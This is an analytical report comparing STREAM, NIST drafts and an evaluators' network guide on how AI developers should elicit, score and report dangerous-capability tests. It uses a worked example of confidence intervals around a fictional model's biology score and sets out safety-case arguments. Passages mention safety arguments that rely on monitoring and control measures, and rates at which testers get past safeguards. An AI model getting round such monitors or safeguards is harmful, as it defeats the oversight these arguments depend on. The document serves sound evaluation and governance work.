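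Evaluators who adjust prompts can also overestimate a model's capabilities. Suppose they try 20 prompts on the same 50 questions, and the model's true success rate is 50% with every prompt. Some prompts will score higher than others by luck. If luck affected each prompt separately, the best of the 20 would score about 63% on average. The real effect would be smaller, because questions that are easy with one prompt tend to be easy with the others, but the best score would still be too high. The Network describes using the same questions for tuning and for the final result as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

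To prevent it, the Network advises evaluators to divide the questions into three sets with no overlap. They use two to five questions to explore the model's behavior by hand. They use another 70–80% of the questions for tuning, when they compare prompts and settings. They keep the last 20–30% for the final score and don't look at those questions until tuning is over. With a benchmark of 200 questions, for example, they might explore with four, tune with 146 and report the result on 50.

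The Network explains in a footnote that these shares are only a rule of thumb. The absolute number of questions for exploring and tuning is usually what matters, so evaluators with a very large benchmark don't need to use three-quarters of it for tuning. The shares are more of a problem for small tests. Under them, Anthropic's set of 33 bioweapons knowledge questions for Claude Opus 4 would leave only seven to ten for the final score, so a single answer would move the result by at least ten percentage points. The Network advises evaluators to calculate how many questions they need but sets no minimum.

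It also recommends that evaluators keep a record of which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final ones. For each change to a prompt, they should note what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. If a report gives only the final settings, readers can't know how many the evaluators tried or whether they dropped one that had produced a more worrying score.

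McCaslin and colleagues ask for less on both points. Their elicitation criteria don't require a developer to state whether it kept the final questions separate from those it used for tuning. In their sample answer, a fictional developer tests its methods on "a representative subset of items" and doesn't report whether it left those items out of the final score. The developer also gives the model extra attempts, with different prompts, at questions on which it first scored badly. This could be a fair way to look for the upper limit of a capability, but only if readers understand that the evaluators used the grades to decide which questions to retry.

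The table sets STREAM's demands beside the Network's. "Minimum" and "full credit" refer to STREAM's grades.

| Detail | STREAM | The Network |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | brief description (minimum); design process and, if possible, examples (full credit) | document each change, the reason and the effect |
| Reasoning effort and budget | limits on time or tokens (full credit) | report the reasoning effort with the results |
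| Randomness settings | full credit | document and justify |
| Several attempts per question | minimum, as part of how the evaluators generated answers | document the number and how they combined the scores |
| Tools | minimum | mostly left to guidance on agents |
| Whether safeguards were active | minimum | document and justify |
| Settings tried and dropped | results of major variations relevant to safety, or a statement that there were none (minimum) | keep a record, with reasons |
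| Separate questions for the final score | not among the criteria | recommended, with a documented split |

The verbs in the last column can affect how much gets published. The Network mostly asks evaluators to "document" things, which they can do in private files. It uses "report" for only a few items, including reasoning effort and any sign in the transcripts that a model had recognised the test. An evaluator could follow nearly all of the advice and publish very little, whereas STREAM gives developers credit only for what is in the report. The Network also phrases almost all of its advice with "should", so evaluators can skip any of it.

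### Tests outside the Network's guide

The Network's advice covers only automated tests of language models that use existing benchmarks and are graded by software. It does not cover how to build new tests or interpret results. It also excludes tests of safeguards, assessments of whether a model performs at a professional's level in a specialised field, and studies of what a model tends to do rather than what it can do.

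The Network's advice also excludes two kinds of evaluation that matter a great deal for frontier safety reports. The first is tests of agents, which use tools over many steps. The Network considers much of its advice applicable to these tests but refers readers to NIST's draft and METR's protocol for the extra difficulties. The second is uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a task with a model's help than without it. Participants in these studies do much of the eliciting, so their skill and training with the model can change the result.

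NIST has begun to fill the second gap. When it published AI 800-2, it expected to write voluntary guidelines for other kinds of tests. On 24 November 2026 it released a draft on uplift studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, with comments open until 22 February. NIST now uses "SI", for super intelligence, and has renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

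### A template without a field for elicitation

Amironesei and Dunietz's draft on public documentation, NIST AI 300-1, is much less demanding. Its default profile has no field for elicitation. A developer may describe a test's protocol, including every setting, under Evaluation, but nothing in the profile prompts it to give the reasoning effort, the token limit or the number of attempts. Two developers could fill in the same fields for the same benchmark without revealing that one had allowed its model a single quick answer and the other had allowed ten long ones.

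NIST's *Extended Outline* (September 2025) for the documentation standard invited advice on how to include descriptions of testing in its templates, as part of the topic it ranked as most important. But documentation and testing had been separate projects from the start, chosen by NIST as the first two topics for its "zero drafts" in response to community feedback. The people who drafted the documentation template may therefore have expected the details of testing to go elsewhere.

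Official guidance on elicitation is specific for evaluators but not for documentation. The difference seems partly due to the intended reader, since technical staff can use a list of settings that would mean little to the general public. However, a third NIST draft is imprecise even though it is written for evaluators.

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces a four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments. ("TEVV" stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) NIST intends it for everything from statistical models to agents and stresses that users can adapt it. The framework includes practical guidance and a worked example, but each organisation decides what to measure and how. STREAM, by contrast, gives very specific guidance on documentation.

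A document's breadth explains these cases better than its audience does. AI 800-2, the Network's guide and STREAM each deal with a limited class of tests, while AI 300-1 and the TEVV-Athlon framework have to work for almost any kind of AI. A token limit makes sense for a language model but not for a system that sorts X-ray images, so a general template can hardly require one. AI 300-1's rules would still allow one in a profile for language models. Five documents, three of them from one agency, are too few to settle the matter, but they are evidence against the idea that official bodies cannot write precisely, since the Network's ten members published percentages.

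### What developers hold back

Developers have some legitimate reasons not to publish a full account of elicitation. A detailed description of how to elicit a model's full capabilities in dangerous biology might help someone who wants to do harm. The methods may also have commercial value, because prompts and scaffolding that raise a score on a laboratory test could also improve a product. Writing everything up also takes time from safety teams that already work to tight release schedules.

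The weakest of these objections is that reporting takes too much time and money. Most of the work is in the elicitation itself, and a team that has spent weeks on it can usually describe its methods in a page or two. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that outside evaluators fill in the parts they know best. An evaluator who keeps the records that the Network recommends will already have most of the material. The burden is more serious for small outside teams that have to pay for the extra runs, and the Network considers it an open question which practices they should prioritize when they can't afford them all.

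McCaslin and colleagues accept the worries about misuse and trade secrets, which are harder to dismiss. They consulted biosecurity experts and people who knew how AI companies run these tests, and removed or changed the criteria these advisers considered too sensitive. A developer can withhold details that remain sensitive without losing credit if it publishes a statement from an independent third party that has seen them and can vouch for the work.

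The value of such a statement depends on what the third party did. If an institute wrote that it "reviewed Tamarack AI's elicitation methods and found them appropriate", readers would learn little. They would learn far more if it wrote that it had read every prompt, seen the results of the discarded settings, rerun 50 questions with its own methods and raised the score by only two points. McCaslin and colleagues' elicitation criteria do not specify which checks the third party must make, so either statement might satisfy a grader.

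Some outside bodies already have the necessary access. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers often gave CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards. An agency with this access could compare a company's elicitation with its own. But the agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and the agency may not be free to publish much of what it finds there.

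A private evaluator can speak more openly but may depend on the developer for access. It may also let the developer edit its summary, as METR did with Anthropic. A developer may need such a review to keep hazardous details out of print, but it could also use the review to soften criticism. A useful statement would therefore mention any changes the developer requested, or at least confirm that none altered the third party's conclusions.

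## Reporting statistical uncertainty

A score is inexact even after careful elicitation. Suppose Tamarack AI gives Tamarack 3 a second test, with 100 questions about faults in laboratory experiments, and the model answers 62 correctly. Another 100 questions on the same subject would probably have given a slightly different score. The same questions might also have given a different score on another day, because a language model's output is partly random. If the model wrote out its answers, the people or software that graded them may also have made mistakes.

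An error of a few points doesn't matter if the score is far from any threshold that affects a decision. But Tamarack AI decided before the test that it would rule out a dangerous capability if the model scored below 75%. The model scored 13 points below that threshold, and readers need to know whether chance could explain the gap.

### The interval around one score

The calculation comes from ordinary statistics, but AI developers were slow to adopt it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, observed that they usually printed the best score in bold, often without checking whether the lead was more than chance. Miller, who wrote the paper at Anthropic, treats a test's questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen set of similar questions. The true score is the average the model would get on that whole set. The standard error (SE) measures how far the score on one sample typically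 falls from the true score. If each answer is simply right or wrong, and the questions are independent of each other, the formula is:

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Here *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* is the number of questions. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. For Tamarack 3, the standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38/100), or 4.9 percentage points, and the interval is 52.5% to 71.5%. The whole interval is below 75%, so the company seems justified in ruling out the capability.

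Readers can calculate this themselves if a report gives the score and the number of questions, but the corrections below require facts that only the evaluator has.

### Questions that come in groups

Suppose the 100 questions cover 25 experiments, with four questions on each. The model's answers about the same experiment will tend to be right or wrong together, because they all depend on understanding that experiment. The company therefore learns less about the model than it would from 100 unrelated questions.

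To correct for this, Miller uses clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. For every pair of questions in the same group, the evaluator multiplies the two scores' deviations from the average, then sums the products and divides by *n*². Adding the result to the square of the simple standard error gives the square of the clustered standard error.

If the correlation between answers in the same group is 0.5, the average product is 0.5 × 0.62 × 0.38, or 0.118. Each group of four has 12 pairs, counting each pair in both orders, so there are 300 pairs in total. The correction is 300 × 0.118/10,000, or about 0.0035. Adding it to the square of the simple standard error, 0.0024, gives 0.0059, which is 2.5 times the uncorrected square. For groups of equal size *m* and correlation *r*, a shortcut is to multiply the uncorrected square by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, which is also 2.5 here.

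The 100 questions now provide only as much information as 40 independent ones, so the standard error rises to 7.7 points and the interval widens to about 47–77%. Because the interval includes scores above 75%, the company can no longer rule out the capability under its own rule, even though the model's answers are the same.

The result is close enough to the threshold that the choice of method matters. A developer who cares only about the upper end could use a one-sided 95% bound, which replaces 1.96 with 1.645 and puts the limit at 74.6%, just under the threshold. With only 25 groups, a careful statistician would probably use a slightly larger multiplier, 1.71, which puts the limit at 75.1%, just over it. Each choice is defensible, so a developer who chooses the method after seeing the score can decide which side of the threshold the limit falls on. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large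 Language Models* (2026) describes planning experiments and drafting reports before starting to evaluate the model as best practice.

The correlation of 0.5 is invented, but it makes the corrected standard error for Tamarack's test 1.58 times the simple one, which is a realistic ratio. Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three popular tests. The ratio was 3.05 on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics questions in many languages, and 1.10 on the reading test RACE-H. Miller concluded that the confidence intervals for reading tests in the Llama 3 technical report were probably too narrow.

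Tamarack AI could have foreseen the problem by running a power analysis, which estimates how many questions a test needs to give a clear answer. If the model's true score is 62% and the questions are grouped in the same way, the company needs about 275 questions for an 80% chance that the whole 95% interval falls below 75%. The Network recommends that evaluators use power analysis where possible and balance the result against cost.

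### Running the same questions again

Evaluators can also ask the model each question several times and average the results. This reduces the uncertainty from the model's randomness, but not the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Miller gives an example in which the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Asking each question twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, asking four times cuts it by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

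Ten runs of 100 questions are therefore not equivalent to 1,000 questions. If Tamarack AI ran the test ten times, got 620 correct answers and put 1,000 into the simple formula, it would get an interval of 59% to 65%, which would be far too narrow for a claim about the wider subject. In *Beyond the Singular*, Zhang, Cai and Chen look at the opposite mistake of taking a single answer to each question and ignoring its randomness. They propose a statistical model that uses several answers to each question.

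Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, to make a model's answers more consistent, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that setting. At a lower temperature, a model taking a true/false test may always be right on questions it would have gotten right 60% of the time and always wrong on those it would have gotten right 40% of the time. The total score then depends more heavily on which questions are in the test. In one of Miller's examples, the variance due to the choice of questions triples.

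### When the model never succeeds

Some of the most reassuring results in a safety report are success rates of zero. For example, a developer may report that a model failed every attempt at a long, difficult task, such as breaking into a simulated network. The simple formula for the standard error is useless here, because it gives zero when *p* = 0, however few runs there were.

A different calculation gives a sensible limit. If the model's true chance of success on each independent run is *p*, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper 95% bound is the highest value of *p* for which this chance is still at least 5%, which is about 3/*n*. The true success rate could therefore be as high as about 10% after 30 failures in 30 runs, or about 3% after 100 failures in 100 runs.

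A 3% success rate may be too high for a serious harm. At that rate, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The bound also applies only to the tasks in the test. If the 100 runs were 20 attempts at each of five tasks, they give much less information about other tasks of the same kind.

### Comparing two models

Developers often base their arguments on a comparison with an earlier model, as Anthropic did when it placed Claude Opus 5.5 below CB-2. The difference between two models' scores is more uncertain than either score, unless the evaluator tests both models on the same questions and compares their results question by question.

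Suppose the older Tamarack 2 scored 54% on the same 100 questions. Leaving the groups aside, the new model is eight points ahead. If the evaluator treats the scores as unrelated, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −6 to +22 points. But many of the same questions are probably hard for both models. Miller recommends comparing the models question by question, which removes the variation they share. With a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, the interval shrinks to about −2 to +18 points.

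The company could truthfully report no statistically significant improvement even though the new model could be 18 points better in the wider subject. A small test makes such a finding more likely, so a developer that relies on one should also report the largest increase consistent with the data.

Comparisons with people need the same care. In their sample answers, McCaslin and colleagues invent a model that scores 47.3% (interval 42.1% to 52.5%) and a group of 15 experts who score 62% (interval 51.7% to 72.3%). If the two estimates are independent, the interval for the difference is about 3 to 26 points in the experts' favour, even though the two intervals overlap slightly. Many readers would take the overlap to mean that the experts might be no better. Because overlap is a poor test, a report that makes a comparison should state the uncertainty of the difference itself.

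### Mistakes in grading

Random grading mistakes add noise, while consistent ones shift the score and its interval. Suppose the software that grades Tamarack's test rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones. A measured score of 62% then corresponds to a true score of about 67%, because 0.67 × 0.90 + 0.33 × 0.05 is about 0.62. Applying the same correction to both ends of the simple interval gives about 56% to 78%. The company's conclusion wouldn't hold even if all 100 questions were independent, and a longer test graded by the same software wouldn't help.

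The Network advises evaluators who use language models as graders to check the grades against human judgements on a representative sample. Evaluators may also use several graders, or improve the estimate by combining a small set of human grades with the large set of automated ones.

McCaslin and colleagues require a report to state, at minimum, whether the developer compared an automated grader with experts or another automated grader. To earn full credit, the report must also give a measure of agreement, or an explanation if there was no check. In their sample answer, three experts grade 10% of 1,920 responses, and their grades have a correlation of about 0.8 with the automated grader's. Correlation alone would not reveal the problem in Tamarack's test, because an automated grader that marks every answer a little too harshly could still rank the answers almost exactly as the experts do.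 The developer would also have to report the average difference between the two sets of grades.

### What each text asks for

STREAM requires reports to give a measure of uncertainty with each test's main result and to state the level of any confidence interval. An unlabelled error bar of five points either way could show one standard error or a 95% interval, which is about twice as wide for the same data. Reports need to state the number of runs only to earn full credit. A report that compares the model with people must also give the uncertainty of the human score to earn full credit on that criterion.

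McCaslin and colleagues leave the choice of measure to the evaluator, and their criterion doesn't require evaluators to state which sources of variation the measure covers or whether the questions come in groups. In their invented example, a model has a mean of 47.3% and a standard deviation of 8.2 points over ten runs. Dividing 8.2 by the square root of ten and doubling the result gives 5.2 points, which is the distance from the mean to each end of their interval, so the interval seems to cover only the variation between runs. If so, it would have to be wider to cover the choice of questions too, but readers would have to work this out themselves. Tamarack AI could likewise publish its first interval, 52.5% to 71.5%, and get full credit for it under STREAM if it also gave the number of runs.

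Amironesei and Dunietz's default profile has an optional field on the stability and reproducibility of results, which may include confidence intervals. They explain that this information lets readers judge whether performance claims are stable enough to support deployment decisions. That is a good reason to recommend the field rather than leave it optional. The profile does recommend reporting the score itself, so a developer could follow every recommendation and publish "62%" with no interval. Because the number of questions is also optional, a reader might not be able to calculate even a simple interval.

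NIST's draft on benchmark tests, AI 800-2, is more demanding. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), written by researchers who study the reliability of AI agents, discusses the draft's analysis and reporting practices one by one. NIST advises evaluators to quantify uncertainty and identifies two sources that add together, the model's random choice of words and the choice of test questions. It also warns that a statistical analysis may not account for changes in prompt format or test conditions. Other practices cover sharing evaluation details and qualifying claims carefully.

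NIST also suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual questions alongside the totals. These could be more useful to an expert reader than an interval. If the developer published Tamarack 3's result on each question and the experiment each question belonged to, an outsider could calculate the corrected interval and see that it doesn't support the company's conclusion. Results for single questions are hard to interpret when the questions are secret, as they often are in dangerous biology. A developer could still publish the results with ID numbers in place of the questions, as long as it showed which questions belonged to the same experiment.

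| Text | Uncertainty of the score | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | minimum | full credit |
| NIST AI 300-1, default profile | optional | no field of its own |
| NIST AI 800-2, draft | recommended | one of the test's settings, with advice to document them |
| The Network's guide | recommended | recommended, in the evaluator's records |

On statistical uncertainty, NIST's AI 800-2 is closer to STREAM than to NIST's own AI 300-1. The breadth of AI 300-1 is a weaker excuse here than it is for elicitation, because the accuracy of an X-ray classifier has a standard error just as a language model's does. NIST could have recommended reporting a measure of uncertainty with every numerical result without favouring one type of AI.

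### Two meanings of accuracy

In February 2026, NIST published a more advanced treatment of the subject, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026). The paper separates two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions in a test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the questions that could have been in the test.

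If Tamarack 3 gave the same answers every time, its benchmark accuracy would be 62%, with no uncertainty except from grading. Its generalized accuracy would still have the wide interval, because the 100 questions are only a sample. A developer who says a model can't troubleshoot dangerous experiments is making a claim about generalized accuracy, since an attacker's problems won't be the ones in the test. Reporting the interval for benchmark accuracy would make that claim look more certain than it is.

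Keller and colleagues tested 22 frontier language models on three common benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. NIST's *New Report* summarizes the work and compares methods on GPQA-Diamond. The intervals for generalized accuracy were wider than those for benchmark accuracy, and some pairs of models differed significantly only in benchmark accuracy. The ordinary average with its simple standard error gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy but unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy.

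The paper's main proposal is to use generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other sciences but rare in AI testing. In a simple version, the evaluator assumes each AI model has an ability *a*, each question has a difficulty *d*, and the chance *p* of a correct answer follows the equation log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *d*. An AI model with ability 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. "Mixed" means the equation combines fixed quantities, such as the abilities, with difficulties that the evaluator treats as random draws from a wider set of questions. After estimating the abilities and difficulties from the answers, the evaluator can predict how well each AI model would do on new questions from that set.

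On GPQA-Diamond, this method gave similar scores to the simpler methods but narrower intervals for generalized accuracy. The extra precision is real only if the method's additional assumptions about the questions are roughly right, and the method offers some ways to check them. Keller and colleagues also had answers from 22 models for estimating the questions' difficulty. A developer with one new model and a private test has much less data, so it may gain less precision.

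The method can also show where variation comes from. A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, one made up of word problems about tables and the other of questions about whether arguments were logically valid. On the logic tasks, the models were more likely to get the same question right on one try and wrong on another, while on the table tasks their results varied more between problems. A user who can try several times and check the answers would therefore gain more on the logic tasks, although the averages are almost the same.

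Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were especially hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. NIST thinks the labels may be wrong, or that different questions may be hard for people and for models. This matters for developers who rely on a model's failure at "expert" questions.

AI 800-3 is a research paper by six named authors that NIST published in its own series. No standards committee voted on it, and it doesn't set requirements that a developer could claim to meet. In form it is closer to Miller's paper than to an ISO standard. It shows that staff at an official agency can write highly technical work, but not that a committee would adopt it. Keller and colleagues urge evaluators to choose an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions, which would include saying which kind of accuracy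 a result describes. Any reporting standard could adopt this recommendation without requiring mixed models.

### The Princeton comment on reliability

The Princeton researchers responded to AI 800-2 because they think an average, even with a good interval, leaves out too much. Suppose two agents each complete 70% of tasks on average. One always succeeds at the same tasks and always fails at the rest, while the other has a 70% chance of completing any task. If each task is run five times, the first agent succeeds on all five runs for 70% of tasks, and the second does so for about 17%. The first agent's owner can find the tasks it fails at and avoid giving it those tasks, but the second agent may fail at any task.

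The researchers draw on safety engineering in fields such as aviation and nuclear power to divide reliability into four parts. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way under the same conditions. Robustness is how well it performs when conditions change, such as when someone rephrases the instructions. Predictability is whether it can identify when it is likely to fail, and safety is how much harm its failures cause. The researchers measured these with twelve metrics in more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, running each task five times.

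Accuracy rose steadily between the models of early 2024 and those of late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Many agents handled technical breakdowns well yet failed when the same request was worded differently. The researchers call the findings preliminary and note that they used a limited set of benchmarks. The models are at least one generation behind those of autumn 2026, so the gap between accuracy and reliability may have changed.

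They want NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic part of a test. In their reading, the draft presents the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They also want reports to include the variation on each task, the worst outcomes and the range of severity. They say evaluators should not present a single run as proof that a capability is reliable.

How much of this a frontier safety report should include depends on the risk. For an agent that handles a company's files, a rare but disastrous mistake may matter more than average performance, and the Princeton proposals fit well. For misuse, an unreliable capability can still be dangerous because an attacker may need only one good answer, so a developer would be wrong to cite low consistency as reassurance. The Network similarly recommends average scores for describing typical performance and worst-case figures for assessing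 risk. McCaslin and colleagues expect both the mean and the maximum to be informative in most cases, since the highest score usually reveals the most worrying output.

The Princeton researchers also found that errors in a test's answer key distort some measures of reliability. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, an agent that confidently and correctly solved a task could look overconfident because it lost marks to a wrong key. When the researchers used only tasks with verified answers, predictability scores rose for almost all the agents. More runs would not have corrected the error, because the key would have been wrong every time.

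### Precise scores on the wrong test

If evaluators elicited a model's abilities poorly, a confidence interval describes how well the model performs with that elicitation. A larger test narrows the interval but doesn't correct for the poor elicitation. With 10,000 independent questions, Tamarack AI could report a score of 62% with a margin of error of about one point, although better prompts might have raised the score by ten points.

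The test may also measure something other than the capability that matters. Keller, Steed and Bergman write in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* that claims about AI often don't match what the benchmark measured. For instance, a developer may claim to have measured mathematical reasoning when it measured accuracy on a set of mathematics problems. The paper treats this problem, which researchers call construct validity, separately from uncertainty. It also lists how well tests before release predict what happens afterwards as an open question in the field.

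Miller assumes in this calculation that the questions are a random sample from some wider set, but nobody draws test questions at random from all the problems that a weapons programme might face. Experts write the questions they can think of and leave out those that are too sensitive or too hard to grade. The interval therefore applies to the wider set only to the extent that the questions resemble it, and an evaluator has to argue for that resemblance on other grounds. The Network asks evaluators to define what they want to measure, explain why the test is relevant to the real world and discuss its limitations.

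A confidence interval also does not account for a change in answer format. A correct 95% interval around o3's score on OpenAI's version of the virology test would have accounted for the choice of questions and the randomness in the answers, but not the effect of switching to SecureBio's harder format.

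## Stating the argument that a model is safe

A developer can test a model carefully, describe how it elicited the answers, give a correct interval for every score and still not explain why the results justify a release. Suppose Tamarack AI reports that Tamarack 3 scored 62% on the test of laboratory faults, with a 95% interval of 47% to 77%, and then announces that the model is safe. The company may believe that a model with this score couldn't help an attacker much, in which case readers should look closely at the test. Or it may believe that the model could help, but that the product's filters would block dangerous requests. Then the test hardly matters, and readers need to know how often people get past the filters.

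McCaslin and colleagues see little consensus on how to interpret evaluation results or use them in decisions, so they want developers to show how they did both. Developers are often best placed to interpret the results because they know the model and the tests, but outsiders can't tell whether an interpretation is reasonable unless they see the steps that led to it.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

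Engineers in safety-critical industries set out these steps in a safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. British law has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

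A safety case has a main claim that the developer wants readers to accept, evidence such as test results, records and expert opinion, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Most claims about safety are too broad for one test to settle, so the developer divides the main claim into narrower ones, and divides those again until it has evidence for each. The developer also has to specify the setting in which the model will be used, because a model that is safe enough behind a filtered service may not be safe enough as a free download.

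Two papers from 2024 did much to bring the idea to frontier AI. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes four kinds of argument. A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls such as monitoring would prevent one, or that the model would behave well even though it could do harm. For much more powerful systems, it might instead rely on the judgement of AI advisers that have earned trust. The first argument no longer works once a model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe. For example, OpenAI could not use it for GPT-6 Astra's cyberattack skills because it had placed the model at its "Critical" level.

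In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that it doesn't pose unacceptable risks. They count training and fine-tuning as development, so a developer might need a safety case long before it has a product to sell.

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere then wrote examples of such arguments. A 2024 template by Goemans and colleagues shows how a developer could argue that a model lacks dangerous cyberattack skills. The developer describes how attackers might use the model, derives test tasks from those descriptions, chooses the test settings and links the results to the main claim. Later sketches cover control measures and safeguards against misuse.

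McCaslin and colleagues call safety cases an excellent example of connecting evidence to conclusions, but think a full safety case is much more detailed than a model report needs to be. STREAM therefore asks developers for many of the parts of a safety case without asking them to combine them into one.

### An argument from inability

Suppose Tamarack AI wants to argue that releasing Tamarack 3 would not give a small group of novices enough help to make a known biological weapon. It could rely on five premises:

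1. Such a group can't succeed without expert help in finding out why laboratory experiments fail.
2. The company's test would reveal this ability if the model had it.
3. The company's evaluators got as much out of the model as the group could.
4. The model scored below the level of concern by a clear margin.
5. Nothing that happens after release will raise the model's ability enough to matter.

The conclusion is reasonable if all five are true. If any is false, the company hasn't shown that the model is harmless, though it may be.

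**The harm requires the capability.** This premise fails if the group could hire an expert, or if the model could help in another way that didn't need laboratory skill. STREAM requires a report to describe, at minimum, the type of attacker, the kind of misuse and the AI capabilities of concern. In McCaslin and colleagues' sample answer, the attackers have at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. The fictional developer assumes that specialised laboratory techniques are a major barrier for them, and reports that its expert consultants often describe troubleshooting as a necessary step. STREAM doesn't require the developer to show that the attackers have no way round this barrier.

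Amironesei and Dunietz include no field for this kind of description in NIST's default profile. A developer could put it under "Risk and Impact Analyses", but they recommend that field only if people have already documented harm from the model or similar ones.

**The test would reveal the capability.** A model that fails an easy test probably lacks the capability, but passing one is much weaker evidence that a model has the capability. STREAM therefore asks developers to say, at minimum, whether a score on each test could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability. For full credit, they must give the score ranges that would rule the capability in or out, justify them, and state whether they chose them before running the test. If a test plays little part in the safety assessment, the developer gets full credit for saying so.

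In the sample answer, novices score 60% on a multiple-choice test, and the fictional developer treats any lower score from the model as strong evidence that it lacks expert-level skill. A score of 60% or more is only weak evidence that the model has the skill, and means further testing is needed. The developer admits that about 30% of the questions concern techniques that most attackers wouldn't need.

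A model that scores below the threshold could still be useful to novices. Suppose the novices correctly answer 60 of 100 questions and the model answers 55, including 25 that the novices got wrong. With the model's help, the novices could reach 85, provided they knew when to trust it. To rule out useful help, the developer would have to compare which questions the novices and the model answered correctly, or run a study in which people work with the model.

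**The elicitation was strong enough.** STREAM's elicitation criteria let readers compare the evaluators' methods with what a realistic attacker might do, but don't require the developer to make this comparison. An attacker may also have more time than the evaluators.

**The score was clearly below the threshold.** Tamarack AI's argument fails at this step because its corrected interval extends past its own 75% threshold. STREAM calls for the score, its uncertainty and the threshold, but none of its criteria call for comparing them and stating the margin. NIST's default profile has no field for the threshold.

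**The capability won't grow too much after release.** Users find better prompts and connect models to new tools, so a model may become more useful to an attacker even if its parameters stay the same. At minimum, STREAM requires developers to state how performance might improve over the next three to six months and how this would affect the risk. For models that anyone can download, they must also look 12 to 24 months ahead. Full credit requires an explanation and a tentative prediction of when a model in the same family might reach an important threshold.

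In the sample answer, a fictional developer expects users to improve performance on most chemical and biological tasks by a factor of about 1.3 within three to four months. If Tamarack 3's score on its test rose by the same factor, it would go from 62% to 81% and pass the company's threshold. The developer in the sample answer believes such an increase would probably push its own model into a higher risk level, so it introduces the stronger monitoring for that level on the day of release. It therefore no longer relies on inability alone. NIST's default profile recommends describing post-release monitoring, which could reveal an increase after it happens, but the profile doesn't ask for a forecast.

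| Premise | STREAM | NIST default profile |
|---|---|---|
| The harm requires the capability | attacker, misuse and capability (minimum), but no proof that the capability is necessary | no field of its own, but could go in a risk analysis |
| The test would reveal it | whether the score is strong evidence (minimum), with thresholds (full credit) | recommends giving the limitations of tests |
| Elicitation was strong enough | methods (minimum), with details (full credit) | no field |
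| The score was clearly below the threshold | score and uncertainty (minimum), threshold (full credit) | score recommended, uncertainty optional, no field for the threshold |
| Capability won't grow too much | short-term forecast (minimum) | no forecast, but monitoring recommended |

Another STREAM criterion requires a report to state what the developer concluded about the model's capability and risk, and how this affected its decisions. For full credit, the report must also explain how much each test contributed to the conclusion and describe any other important evidence. In McCaslin and colleagues' sample report, a study of novices working with the model is the primary evidence, and a well-known multiple-choice benchmark is only supporting evidence. The fictional developer also relies on internal tests of 12 threat scenarios that it can't describe in detail. It rates these tests as important,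 so readers have to take part of the argument on trust.

NIST's draft allows for an argument like this. Amironesei and Dunietz recommend that documentation include as much as readers need to know about the decisions behind a model. They also let developers organise their information by risk, putting most of it in the risk analysis and referring to it from the other fields. Tamarack AI could put its whole safety case there. But the default profile has no field for the developer's reasons for releasing the model.

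### Results that would have changed the conclusion

Readers can judge an argument better if they know what would have made the developer reject it. STREAM requires a report to state which results or other evidence could have significantly changed the conclusion. For full credit, the report must also state whether the developer registered its interpretation in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. The developer may change its mind later but should say so.

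Before running its tests, the developer in McCaslin and colleagues' example tells the British and American government testing institutes that it will move the model to a higher risk level if at least three of five conditions are met. One condition is that the model improves novices' results by 30 percentage points or more, and another is that testers get past the safeguards at least 40% of the time.

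The rule is clear, but it may not be a good one. Even if the model doubled novices' success rate from 40% to 80% and testers got past the safeguards every time, the risk level would stay the same as long as the other three conditions weren't met. The developer would still get full credit, but readers could see the problem and object to it. Zvi Mowshowitz complained that outsiders had no such rule to examine for Claude Mythos 5.2.

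STREAM also scores reports on whether they state how long the safety team had to consider the results before release. A general statement earns half credit, and a rough figure earns the full point. McCaslin and colleagues write that some developers have allowed only hours or days, which they see as a sign of a hurried approach to risk. In their sample, the tests end on 23 December, the team discusses them from 1 to 15 January, and the company releases the model on 25 January. A figure shows outsiders how much time pressure the team was under, though two weeks of discussion are of little use if the team has no power to delay the release.

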